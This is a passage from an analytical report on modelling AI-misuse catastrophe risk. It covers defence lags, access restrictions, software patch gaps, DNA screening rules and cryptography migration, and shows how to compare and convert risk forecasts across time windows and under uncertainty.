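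Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, and then implementing it and measuring whether it works. D in the formula is the time one round of that cycle takes. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience". Their example of smoking shows how slow the cycle can be, since decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and the measures that reduced it. This kind of delay comes from the last part of the cycle, where better forecasts of AI capabilities help least.

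### Using the interval or extending it

Toner argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to stop malicious actors from ever getting AI that they could use to cause a catastrophe. The three would do this by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts that some people would attempt catastrophic attacks with AI and that society cannot yet reliably stop such attacks.

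The disagreement is over whether the restriction can last. Toner distinguishes controls on the most advanced systems at any given time, which affect a few companies with enormous computers, from controls on a fixed level of capability, which affect more and more people as that level gets cheaper to reach. Nuclear controls would face the same problem if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover private citizens, which Toner considers ineffective and a threat to freedom.

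Restrictions also have drawbacks while they are effective. Limits on an AI system's knowledge of virology hinder students and medical researchers as well as attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon add that outsiders cannot easily check a company's claims about a model that few people are allowed to use, and that managed access creates inequality between organisations that have access and those that do not.

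The case for restricting access for longer is strongest where no good defence is expected. In the running example, if the best available defence removes only 20% of the added hazard and arrives after three years, the ten-year risk is 12.5%. Keeping the capability from attackers for five years, with no defence afterwards, would reduce the risk to 8.6%. A defence that removes 90% of the added hazard after the same three-year lag would give a lower risk than the restriction, at 7.2%. Biology may be closer than cybersecurity to the case with the weak defence, since Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, calls biological vulnerabilities "drastically harder to patch". But the comparison also assumes that a five-year restriction would hold. Teran mentions reports that people gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model within days of its announcement, although the company had limited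 it to vetted partners.

Toner supports holding back openly available versions of new capabilities for months or years. Toner and the advocates of longer restriction differ mainly in what they expect to happen during the delay. In the running example with a three-year lag, suppose attackers gain access six months later. The ten-year risk falls from 7.2% to 6.6% if defenders keep to their original schedule, but only to 7.1% if they relax and also finish six months late.

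Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's experience with Covid-19 as an example of a government wasting time it could have used to prepare. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the Chinese vaccines were less potent than the best foreign ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. For cyber defence, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that a water utility could run, and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already investing more than $40 million in automated patching for hospitals.

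### What a 30-day head start buys

Governments and companies sometimes arrange for defenders to get access to a model before its release. If government testers receive a model 30 days early and the warning brings the defence forward by the full 30 days, L falls by 0.082 years. In the running example, this reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.082 × 1.2% × 90%, or about 0.09 percentage points, and lowers the ten-year risk from about 7.2% to 7.1%.

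That is small because a month is short compared with three years. Where defenders respond within weeks, a month can matter a great deal. If a company needs 45 days to repair its software after learning what a new model can find, a 30-day head start cuts the lag by two thirds, from 45 days of exposure to 15.

The head start is even shorter for some open-weight models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough time to fix some of the flaws a model finds in widely used software, but it is of little use to a hospital that has to retire an old operating system, and it is negligible compared with the time needed to develop a new vaccine.

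Even a long period of early access lowers the risk only if the people who have it can act on what they learn. Testers who learn that a model can help with a biological weapon may be able to persuade the developer to strengthen its safeguards within a month, but they cannot get a screening law passed in that time. For such slow defences, the analyst should enter how much earlier the defence will be adopted, which may be zero, rather than the length of the early access.

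### When new capabilities arrive faster than defences

Toner warns that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly, and is pessimistic about our chances if society faces several new forms of misuse at once, along with economic disruption and political turmoil, within a few years. Even a single threat might leave too little time to adapt, for instance if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Bernardi and colleagues similarly worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can implement solutions.

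The average number of open gaps is the number of new capabilities per year multiplied by the defence lag in years. With one new capability a year and a three-year lag, one gap is open in the first year, two in the second and three at any time after that, even if every defence arrives on schedule.

In the running example, suppose that a new capability arrives at the start of each of the ten years, that each adds its own 1.2% a year, and that a 90% effective defence against each arrives three years later. The ten-year risk then rises from 7.2% to 32.1%. If each defence arrived after one year instead, the risk would be 18.5%.

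Those figures count each new capability as a separate danger, which probably overstates the risk. A second model that helps beginners with the same laboratory work adds much less risk than the first did. If the ten capabilities shared the original 1.2 points equally, the risk would be 6.4%, slightly below the single-capability figure because most of the hazard would arrive later. An analyst who expects several new capabilities has to specify how much risk each one adds beyond those already in circulation.

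One defence may also cover many capabilities. Suppose the first defence, arriving in year 3, works equally well against all ten. It is then already in place when later capabilities appear, and the risk is 14.9% instead of 32.1%, even with the harsher assumption about what each capability adds. This is an argument for broad measures such as stockpiles of protective equipment, or vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, both of which Toner suggests.

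The count of three open gaps assumes that defenders can work on several problems at once. If one team has to finish each defence before starting the next, and each takes three years, then after nine years nine capabilities will have arrived but only three defences will be ready. That leaves six gaps open, and the number keeps growing. The lag for the latest capability also exceeds three years, because the team must first finish the defences ahead of it in the queue.

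### Software patching

Software repairs are an example of both the race against a single fix and the queue. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the GLM-5.3 test on Firefox, in which the model had up to 48 hours to exploit the "patch gap" in each of six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The patch gap is the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Google's Chrome browser both ship updates weekly.

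If developers publish fixes at random times during the week, each fix ships in the next weekly update, and users install updates immediately, the average patch gap is 3.5 days. An attacker who needs 48 hours after publication to develop a working attack can then use it for an average of 1.8 days before the update arrives, and one who needs 12 hours can use it for an average of 3.0 days. With daily updates, the slower attacker would always be too late and the faster one would have an average of three hours. These figures are optimistic for the defender, because many people postpone updates and some fixes wait for a later release.

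The test is good evidence about the timing of attacks but weaker evidence about their frequency. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, so the $1,000 exploits were not cheap to prepare. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and get them to users faster. Both steps shorten L in the lag formula without the need to invent a better defence.

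A patch gap begins only once a fix exists, and many flaws that AI has found have no fix yet. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the scan found 1,587 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, and by its update of 22 May 2026 they had patched 75 of those, or 14%. Several maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

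That percentage was measured while new flaws were still being found, so it should not be used in a model as the share of flaws that developers will ever fix. It does show that finding flaws had become faster than repairing them. Ee and Kraprayoon explain part of the difference by noting that developers have to test a patch for conflicts with other software, and that the administrators who install it have to keep their own systems running. Skipping the tests to shorten the delay is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

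A long queue of unpatched flaws does not necessarily lead to many attacks. In a study of the first half of 2026, covered by the technology news site The Next Web, the security firm VulnCheck looked for exploitation of 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI-assisted discovery and found it for 14, or 1.3%. VulnCheck concluded that the evidence did not yet justify the alarm about AI discovery. This result is a reason to be wary of estimating attacks by multiplying the number of unpatched flaws by a fixed chance of attack. But the study period ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so it provides little evidence about the rate once cheap open-weight models can do the work. The lag formula therefore needs a measured gap for L and evidence about actual attacks for the added hazard.

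### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laws move more slowly than patches, and progress on screening synthetic DNA has included setbacks. Suppliers that screen orders check whether the DNA matches genetic material from dangerous organisms and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. On 29 April 2024, the White House released a framework that made buying from screening suppliers a condition of federal funding for life science research. On 5 May 2025, a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page of ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

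The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified, and must also check customers and report flagged orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

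The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker buying materials privately would be screened only if the supplier screened all its customers. Suppliers that also serve customers covered by the policy may well do that, since one system is simpler to run than two, but they are not required to. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

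As of mid-November 2026, legislation to cover the whole US market was still pending. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January, and the Senate referred it to committee. The House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in the term that begins in January 2027 and to give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would arrive in early 2028.

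OpenAI's o3 matched the top virology team on the troubleshooting test in April 2025. The funding rule comes into full force two and a half years after that result, and the wider rules would come nearly three years after it. The running example's three-year lag therefore looks reasonable for this defence, but it is measured from a test result, so the true lag is shorter if attackers gained practical help later than the test suggested. For private buyers, the lag continues indefinitely unless Congress acts.

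Screening is also an international problem, because a buyer can order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, examines parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that US requirements could spread through trade because foreign suppliers want American customers. That is plausible for large suppliers, but a company that never sells to the United States would have no such reason to change.

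In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio propose targets for 2030 that go beyond passing a law. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would stop it 72% of the time. With a three-year lag, the ten-year risk in the running example is 8.6% at 72% effectiveness, compared with 7.2% at 90%.

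That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that attackers choose suppliers at random. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the rest, and effectiveness would fall far below 72% with no change in coverage. Joshua and colleagues therefore add a target that policies and public disclosures should leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This makes the defence harder to evaluate from outside, because the list of suppliers an analyst would need should stay secret.

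Effectiveness may also fall over time. Teran reports that analysts worry about the Senate bill's reliance on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, because AI design tools may produce working sequences that resemble nothing on the list. If effectiveness started at 90% in year 3 and declined steadily to 50% by year 10, the ten-year risk would be 8.7% instead of 7.2%. NIST could slow such a decline by carrying out its duty to maintain the list and test the screeners, but the new policy makes that work subject to available funding.

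### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Defenders of encrypted data can be too late even if they finish before the attack becomes possible. An attacker can record encrypted messages today, store them and read them once a method for breaking the encryption exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the condition for this as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the move to new cryptography takes, and z is the time until an attacker can break the old kind. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out while they still matter.

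Suppose an organisation needs five years to change its systems, its records must stay secret for ten years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption eight years from now. The organisation finishes three years before the attack becomes possible, so an ordinary defence lag would be zero. But the last message it sent under the old system, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. Attackers who recorded it can read it from year 8, seven years too soon.

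For digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update really comes from its maker, x is usually close to zero, because a forger must be able to break the system while other computers still trust it. The inequality becomes y > z, and the ordinary lag formula applies again, with L = y − z. An analyst modelling destructive cyberattacks would mostly need this version, while one modelling espionage would need Mosca's full inequality.

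Mosca had quantum computers in mind, but the inequality holds for any way of breaking the old system. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

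In this case the defence already existed, because NIST had published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. But its draft transition plan from that November would have allowed some use of the older public-key algorithms until 2035. If attackers gained a practical way to break those algorithms in 2029 and important systems switched only in 2035, the defence for signatures would lag the attack by six years, even though the standards had been published five years before it.

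The two companies' new schedule shortens only y, the migration time. If migration takes half a year and records must stay secret for ten years, the records are safe only if attackers need at least ten and a half years to break the old encryption. With a five-year migration, attackers would have to need at least 15 years. An organisation can no longer protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

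The disclosure may shorten z, and it also makes z harder to estimate. While the methods stay secret, z for everyone else is the time until another group finds the same weaknesses or obtains the methods, and can afford to use them. Withholding the methods therefore creates an adaptation buffer of unknown length. Two companies reached such results independently, so there is some reason to expect that a third could do so before most organisations have replaced their systems.

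## Choosing the time window and comparing figures

A defence due in year 3 has no effect on the risk over the first two years. In the running example, that risk is 3.0% with or without the defence, so an official who looked only two years ahead would see no reason to pay for it. Over five years, the same defence lowers the risk from 7.2% to 5.2%, and over 25 years from 31.3% to 12.8%.

### Fitting the window to the decision

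A company deciding whether to sell access to a closed model might set the time window to the year or two it expects to offer the model, since it can withdraw access afterwards. The window should run somewhat past the withdrawal, because people would keep any skills they had learned from the model.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but the risk added by its release may still be temporary. Suppose another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later anyway. With no defence in those six months, the earlier release adds 0.5 × 1.2%, or 0.6 percentage points, to the cumulative hazard in the running example. Extending the window from five years to 25 does not change this. If nobody else would have published such a model for five years, the release would add 6 points.

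Governments usually plan over five or ten years, which is long enough for many laws to take effect. The proposed DNA screening rules for the whole US market would take effect in early 2028 at the earliest, so an estimate that stopped at the end of 2027 would include none of their benefit. A window of a generation, or about 25 years, suits decisions about what society can accept permanently, such as the residual hazard. However, the analyst then has to guess attack rates for the 2040s, when the relevant technology may not resemble today's.

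A window with a fixed end date also shrinks as time passes. A forecast "by the end of 2030" covers more than eight years if made in October 2022 and about four if made in December 2026.

### Risks that last and risks that pass

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition persists, from transition risks, which come from passing from one condition to another. An asteroid impact is a state risk, because the cumulative chance of one grows with every year of exposure. When a new capability spreads before a defence is in place, the danger during the undefended years is a transition risk, because it ends once the defence is in place.

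The running example contains both. The baseline and residual hazards together add 0.42% a year indefinitely. During the three undefended years there is a further 1.08% a year, the part that the defence later removes, which comes to 3.24 percentage points in total. For any window of T years that is at least three years long,

cumulative hazard = 0.0042 × T + 0.0324

| Time window | State part | Transition part | Transition share of hazard | Cumulative risk |
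|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.021 | 0.0324 | 61% | 5.2% |
| 10 years | 0.042 | 0.0324 | 44% | 7.2% |
| 25 years | 0.105 | 0.0324 | 24% | 12.8% |
| 100 years | 0.420 | 0.0324 | 7% | 36.4% |

The state part grows without limit, so it eventually pushes the cumulative risk towards 100%. The transition part stops growing after year 3. Most effort should therefore go into getting the defence in place sooner if the concern is the next five years, and into lowering the baseline and the residual hazard if it is the next century.

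The distinction no longer holds if new capabilities keep arriving before defences against earlier ones are ready, because the series of gaps then behaves like a single state risk.

### What a two-year delay achieves

Suppose a developer or government keeps the capability from attackers for the first two years of a ten-year window, and the defence was originally due in year 3. If the defence still arrives in year 3, attackers have one undefended year instead of three. The cumulative hazard falls from 0.0744 to 0.0504, and the risk from 7.2% to 4.9%. If the defenders relax and finish in year 5, attackers still have three undefended years, and the risk falls only to 6.9%.

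That last gain comes from the choice of time window. The delayed case includes eight years of access, while the original case includes ten. If the delayed case is followed for two more years, both cases have ten years of access and the same added hazard of 0.0444, so the delay postponed the risk without preventing any of it. If both windows instead end on the same later date, the delayed case's hazard is still 0.24 percentage points lower, but only because two years of its residual hazard fall after the window ends.

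| Time window | No delay | Two-year delay, defence still in year 3 | Two-year delay, defence slips to year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 5.2% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 25 years | 12.8% | 10.7% | 12.6% |

Over a two-year window, the delay seems to remove four fifths of the risk whatever the defenders do. Estimates of a delay's effect should therefore use a window that ends well after the delay. Analysts should not report postponed risk as prevented, though postponement can still have some value, since people get two safer years and may learn something useful in them.

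### Converting one figure into another

Published forecasts cover different periods, and the way to compare them is to turn each into a rate. If P is the cumulative risk over T years, then

average hazard rate = −ln(1 − P) / T

A 50% risk over five years corresponds to an average rate of 13.9% a year. Dividing 50% by five gives a rate of 10% a year, which would produce a five-year risk of only 39%.

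When a forecaster gives a probability P₁ for an earlier date T₁ and P₂ for a later date T₂, the rate between the two dates is

[ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)] / (T₂ − T₁)

The second formula is better wherever the data allow it, because an average can hide a transition. In the running example, the ten-year risk of 7.2% averages 0.74% a year. Using that average for the first three years gives a risk of 2.2%, half the true 4.4%. Using it for 25 years gives 17.0%, when the true risk is 12.8%.

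The conversion accounts only for the length of the window. Before comparing two rates, the analyst also has to check that they describe the same event, in the same part of the world, starting at about the same time. The analyst also has to check whether each figure is a mean or a median, since a few very worried respondents can raise a mean a lot.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the forecasts that Clancy converted, suits the second formula because it collected forecasts for several dates. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median probabilities that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave 0.01% by 2030, 0.73%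 by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same dates. For a nuclear catastrophe of the same size, superforecasters gave 0.50%, 1.83% and 4%.

The table converts these to yearly rates, counting from the end of October 2022 to the end of each year named.

| Forecast | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
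| AI, experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |

The nuclear rate changes little, as expected for a state risk. The superforecasters' AI rate rises about thirtyfold after 2030 and then falls slightly. Spreading the superforecasters' 2.13% evenly over the century would overstate their forecast for the 2020s more than twentyfold.

The size of the disagreement between the groups also depends on the date. The experts' probability was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100.

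These forecasts cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe, including loss of control, so they are not estimates of misuse risk. They also predate most of the progress that now worries people, so they are better read as a record of past views than as current estimates.

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term risk, so a good short-run record does not show which group to believe about 2100. The next set of questions resolves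 in 2030.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Its 21% figure for AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and other mass harm covers the five years from September 2025, when the first round took place, to September 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it was short enough for experts to use visible trends and long enough for AI capabilities or their use to change sharply.

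In December 2026, a little under four years of the window remain. If no such catastrophe has happened and the rate stays at the 4.7% a year that the 21% implies, the risk for the rest of the window is about 16% rather than 21%, because part of the window has already passed.

The experts also estimated the risk if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Their mean estimate fell to 12%, or 2.6% a year. That is a 46% reduction in the hazard rate, much smaller than the 90% reduction in the running example. But the scenario named no measures, so the experts probably had different ones in mind.

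The Delphi study and the tournament both have forecasts for 2030, but their start dates are three years apart, so the Delphi study's 21% and the tournament experts' 0.35% are not directly comparable. At the tournament experts' average rate, the risk over the Delphi study's five-year window would be 0.21%, a hundredth of the Delphi figure, so matching the windows widens the gap.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the definitions. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, compared with the Delphi study's one million, and the Delphi definition also counts purely financial losses. Suppose, for illustration, that all the Delphi catastrophes involved deaths and that their frequency was inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll. Only about one in 28 would then reach the tournament's threshold, and the Delphi rate would fall to 0.17% a year, still four times the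 tournament experts' 0.043%. Three years of AI progress, the choice of experts, or the Delphi study's use of means instead of medians could explain the rest, but no formula can separate these explanations.

The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the study at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not ask the experts for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

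### Looking back at the Lugar survey

The periods covered by one older forecast have already ended. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 security experts about attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and 85 replied. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) put the combined risk of an attack at "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten.

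The experts were never asked about the combined risk. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce either number from the survey's averages or medians. Treating the four kinds of attack as independent comes close. Their five-year medians were 10%, 10%, 15% and 25%, which give a 48% chance of at least one attack, and the ten-year medians give 67%. But Lugar wrote that the risks were not independent and could not simply be combined by formula. If the conditions that make one kind of attack likely also make the others likely, the combined risk would be lower than these calculations give, which would fit his phrase "as high as".

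Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the questions had occurred by 2024. This refutes some individual answers, including those of the four experts who had put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack at 100%, but it is much weaker evidence against the headline figures. A 50% risk over five years leaves a 50% chance of no attack in that time, and a 70% risk over ten years leaves a 30% chance.

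The decade without an attack should nevertheless lower confidence in the high figures. If someone in 2005 found a 70% forecast and a 5% forecast equally credible, they should now give the 70% forecast only a 24% chance of being right, because ten years without an attack are about three times as likely under the 5% forecast. The number of respondents, 85, does not make the test stronger, because they were all forecasting the same decade. Some of the danger may also have been real but then receded, since the survey was meant to encourage governments to secure weapons and materials.

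Even the claim that no attack happened depends on how "attack" is defined. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Lugar's question was about terrorists, and the United States and other governments blamed the Syrian state, so the attack does not count. But many people who had read only that there was a 70% chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction within ten years would have counted it.

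Others also changed the definitions when they repeated the figures. In a literature appendix to the same work, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list a news headline that gave the 70% as the chance of nuclear terrorism alone. A paper on terror warnings took the experts' average of 29.2% for a nuclear attack anywhere in the world and applied it to the United States. Righetti describes the 50% as the experts' own estimate and leaves out "as high as".

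### How people misjudge accumulated risk

Small risks that people face many times are hard to judge by intuition. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that a fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million car trips, and told others that the chance of dying in a car accident over 50 years of driving is about 1%. The two figures describe nearly the same danger, but people who saw the lifetime figure were more willing to wear seat belts and to support laws requiring them. Shaklee and Fischhoff found in 1990 that people tend to underestimate how quickly the chance of an unwanted pregnancy accumulates over years of contraceptive use. At a 5% yearly failure rate, that chance reaches 40% after ten years.

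An attack is more likely over a longer window even if the yearly risk stays the same. Lugar mistook this for a rising danger when he wrote that the possibility of an attack was "increasing over time". He based this on the experts' median estimate for a nuclear attack, which doubled from 10% over five years to 20% over ten. But a constant rate that gives 10% over five years gives 19% over ten, so the experts expected the later years to be about as dangerous as the earlier ones.

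People also tend to think that an event becomes more likely the longer it goes without happening. Four years into the five-year forecast, with no attack so far, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to be valid. At the constant rate implied by a 50% five-year risk, the chance of an attack in the fifth year was about 13%, the same as in each of the first four.

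Forecasters who do the calculation avoid these mistakes. Williams, reporting on the 2022 tournament's biological questions, describes teams that started with a historical rate of 0.3–0.35% a year for diseases that kill more than 1% of humanity. Extending it to 2100 gave them about 20–24%, which agrees with the formula for 78 years. Most then forecast a lower figure, apparently because they thought modern medicine had made natural epidemics less deadly.

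### The windows in official risk registers

Governments face the same choice when they rank national risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, uses two windows. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials assess malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats can change much faster. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) uses five years. Officials assess AI itself separately, as a long-term "chronic" risk, and consider how it affects the individual threats in the register.

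The register then sorts both kinds of risk into the same probability bands. The 1–5% band means a rate of about 0.5–2.6% a year for a malicious risk but 0.2–1.0% a year for an accident or natural hazard. A terrorist attack and a flood can therefore be in the same band even though the attack is two and a half times as likely in any given year.

Righetti writes that the AI scenario in his model would move epidemics caused by lone attackers into a more worrying category in frameworks like this one. Over two years, his median rates of 0.15% and 1.05% a year give risks of 0.3% and 2.1%, a rise of one band. Over five years, they give 0.7% and 5.1%, a rise of two bands. Rounding 1.05% down to 1.0% lowers the 5.1% to 4.9% and the rise to one band. His rates are for the whole world, so an assessment for Britain would also need to consider how likely each epidemic is to reach the country.

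A two-year window is sensible for deciding how many emergency staff to train, but too short for deciding whether to fund a vaccine or a screening system that will take three years to arrive.

### What a headline figure must state

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) includes the time horizon among the basic questions of a risk analysis. For AI misuse, a headline figure needs a start date as well as an end date, because the risk depends on how much of the window falls before attackers gain the capability and how much falls after the defence arrives. The figure should also come with a definition of the event, including its threshold and location, and the assumptions about access and defences. Readers should be able to tell whether it is the total risk or only the part that AI adds. If it comes from a survey, they should also be able to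 tell who answered and whether it is a mean or a median.

A complete statement for the running example, with illustrative dates, is "If attackers worldwide gain the capability on 1 January 2027 and a defence that removes 90% of the added hazard is in use from 1 January 2030, the probability of at least one human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people anywhere in the world by the end of 2036 is 7.2%, compared with 3.0% without the new capability."

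## Carrying uncertainty through and finding what drives the result

The running example's ten-year risk of 7.2% assumes that the added hazard is exactly 1.2% a year, the defence takes exactly three years to arrive, and it then removes exactly 90% of the added hazard. Nobody knows any of these inputs so precisely. A risk estimate based on one best guess for each input can be far too low, even when every guess is sensible.

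The uncertainty also grows as a calculation gets longer. In the survey of Righetti's reviewers, the typical range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the yearly probability of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

### One best rate or three

Righetti's median yearly rate for the AI scenario is about 1%, with a 5th percentile of 0.15% and a 95th percentile of 13%. A simulation can draw thousands of values from this range, but three are enough for a calculation by hand. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, compared several such shortcuts on about 2,800 differently shaped distributions. The one they found generally best gives the 5th and 95th percentiles a weight of 0.185 each and the median a weight of 0.63.

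The ten-year risk is 1.5% at a rate of 0.15% a year, 9.5% at 1%, and 72.7% at 13%. If the true rate stays the same for the whole decade, someone who accepts Righetti's range should estimate the risk as the weighted average of these three risks, which is 19.7%. Using only the median rate gives 9.5%, less than half as much. Averaging the rates first gives a mean of 3.1% a year, and the resulting ten-year risk of 26.4% is about a third too high.

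| Time window | Risk from the median rate | Risk from the mean rate | Average of the three risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 26.4% | 19.7% |
| 25 years | 22.1% | 53.5% | 32.4% |
| 100 years | 63.2% | 95.3% | 60.9% |

The mean rate gives a good estimate of risk over a single year but a poor one over a generation. Estimates based on the median rate are much too low for short windows and slightly too high over a century.

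More than two thirds of the 19.7% comes from the 13% rate, although that rate has less than a fifth of the weight. Whether the median should be 0.8% or 1.2% therefore matters much less than whether 13% is believable. Reporting the three separate risks next to the average also helps, because 19.7% is not close to any of them.

Three points only roughly approximate a whole distribution. Hammond and Bickel found that the common shortcuts tend to underestimate the mean when a distribution has a long, unbounded tail, as this one probably does. We can check this by fitting a smooth curve through the same percentiles, using two lognormal halves joined at the median. The curve's mean is about 3.4% a year, compared with 3.1% from the three points, but its ten-year risk is about 19%, so the shortcut is accurate enough here.

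### Why the order of averaging matters

Using the mean hazard rate overstates the ten-year risk when the rate is uncertain, because each extra point adds less risk than the one before. Raising the rate from 0 to 10% a year raises the ten-year risk from 0 to 63.2%, but going from 10% to 20% adds only 23.3 points, since the risk cannot pass 100%. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the average ten-year risk is 43.2%, whereas using the mean rate of 10% gives 63.2%.

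This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) traces to a proof by Johan Jensen in 1906. The average of a curve's values is lower than its value at the average input if the curve flattens as it rises, and higher if it gets steeper. Analysts should therefore convert each possible rate into a risk before they average. In a simulation, this means calculating the ten-year risk in every run, rather than averaging the yearly rates across runs and extending that average to ten years.

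The same problem arises whenever something may be lost at an unknown rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes work by Sozou on animals that store food and people who lend money. If they are unsure how quickly stores get raided or borrowers default, they should weight each possible rate by its probability. The chance that the food or money is still there then falls more slowly over time than any single constant rate would imply.

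*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how uncertainty about a yearly rate affects cumulative risk. Treating a forecast of the yearly chance of nuclear war as a known rate gave a 76% risk over 100 years. Treating the rate as uncertain, with similar inputs, gave 57%.

### Known differences and shared uncertainty

Sotos drew the opposite conclusion about his model, in which each of E people has the same yearly probability P of ending civilization. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, he wrote that any distribution of P around a given mean lowers the chance of survival, so the short lifetimes his model gives for civilizations are a best case. This is correct if people differ from one another in known ways, but wrong if everyone shares the same unknown P.

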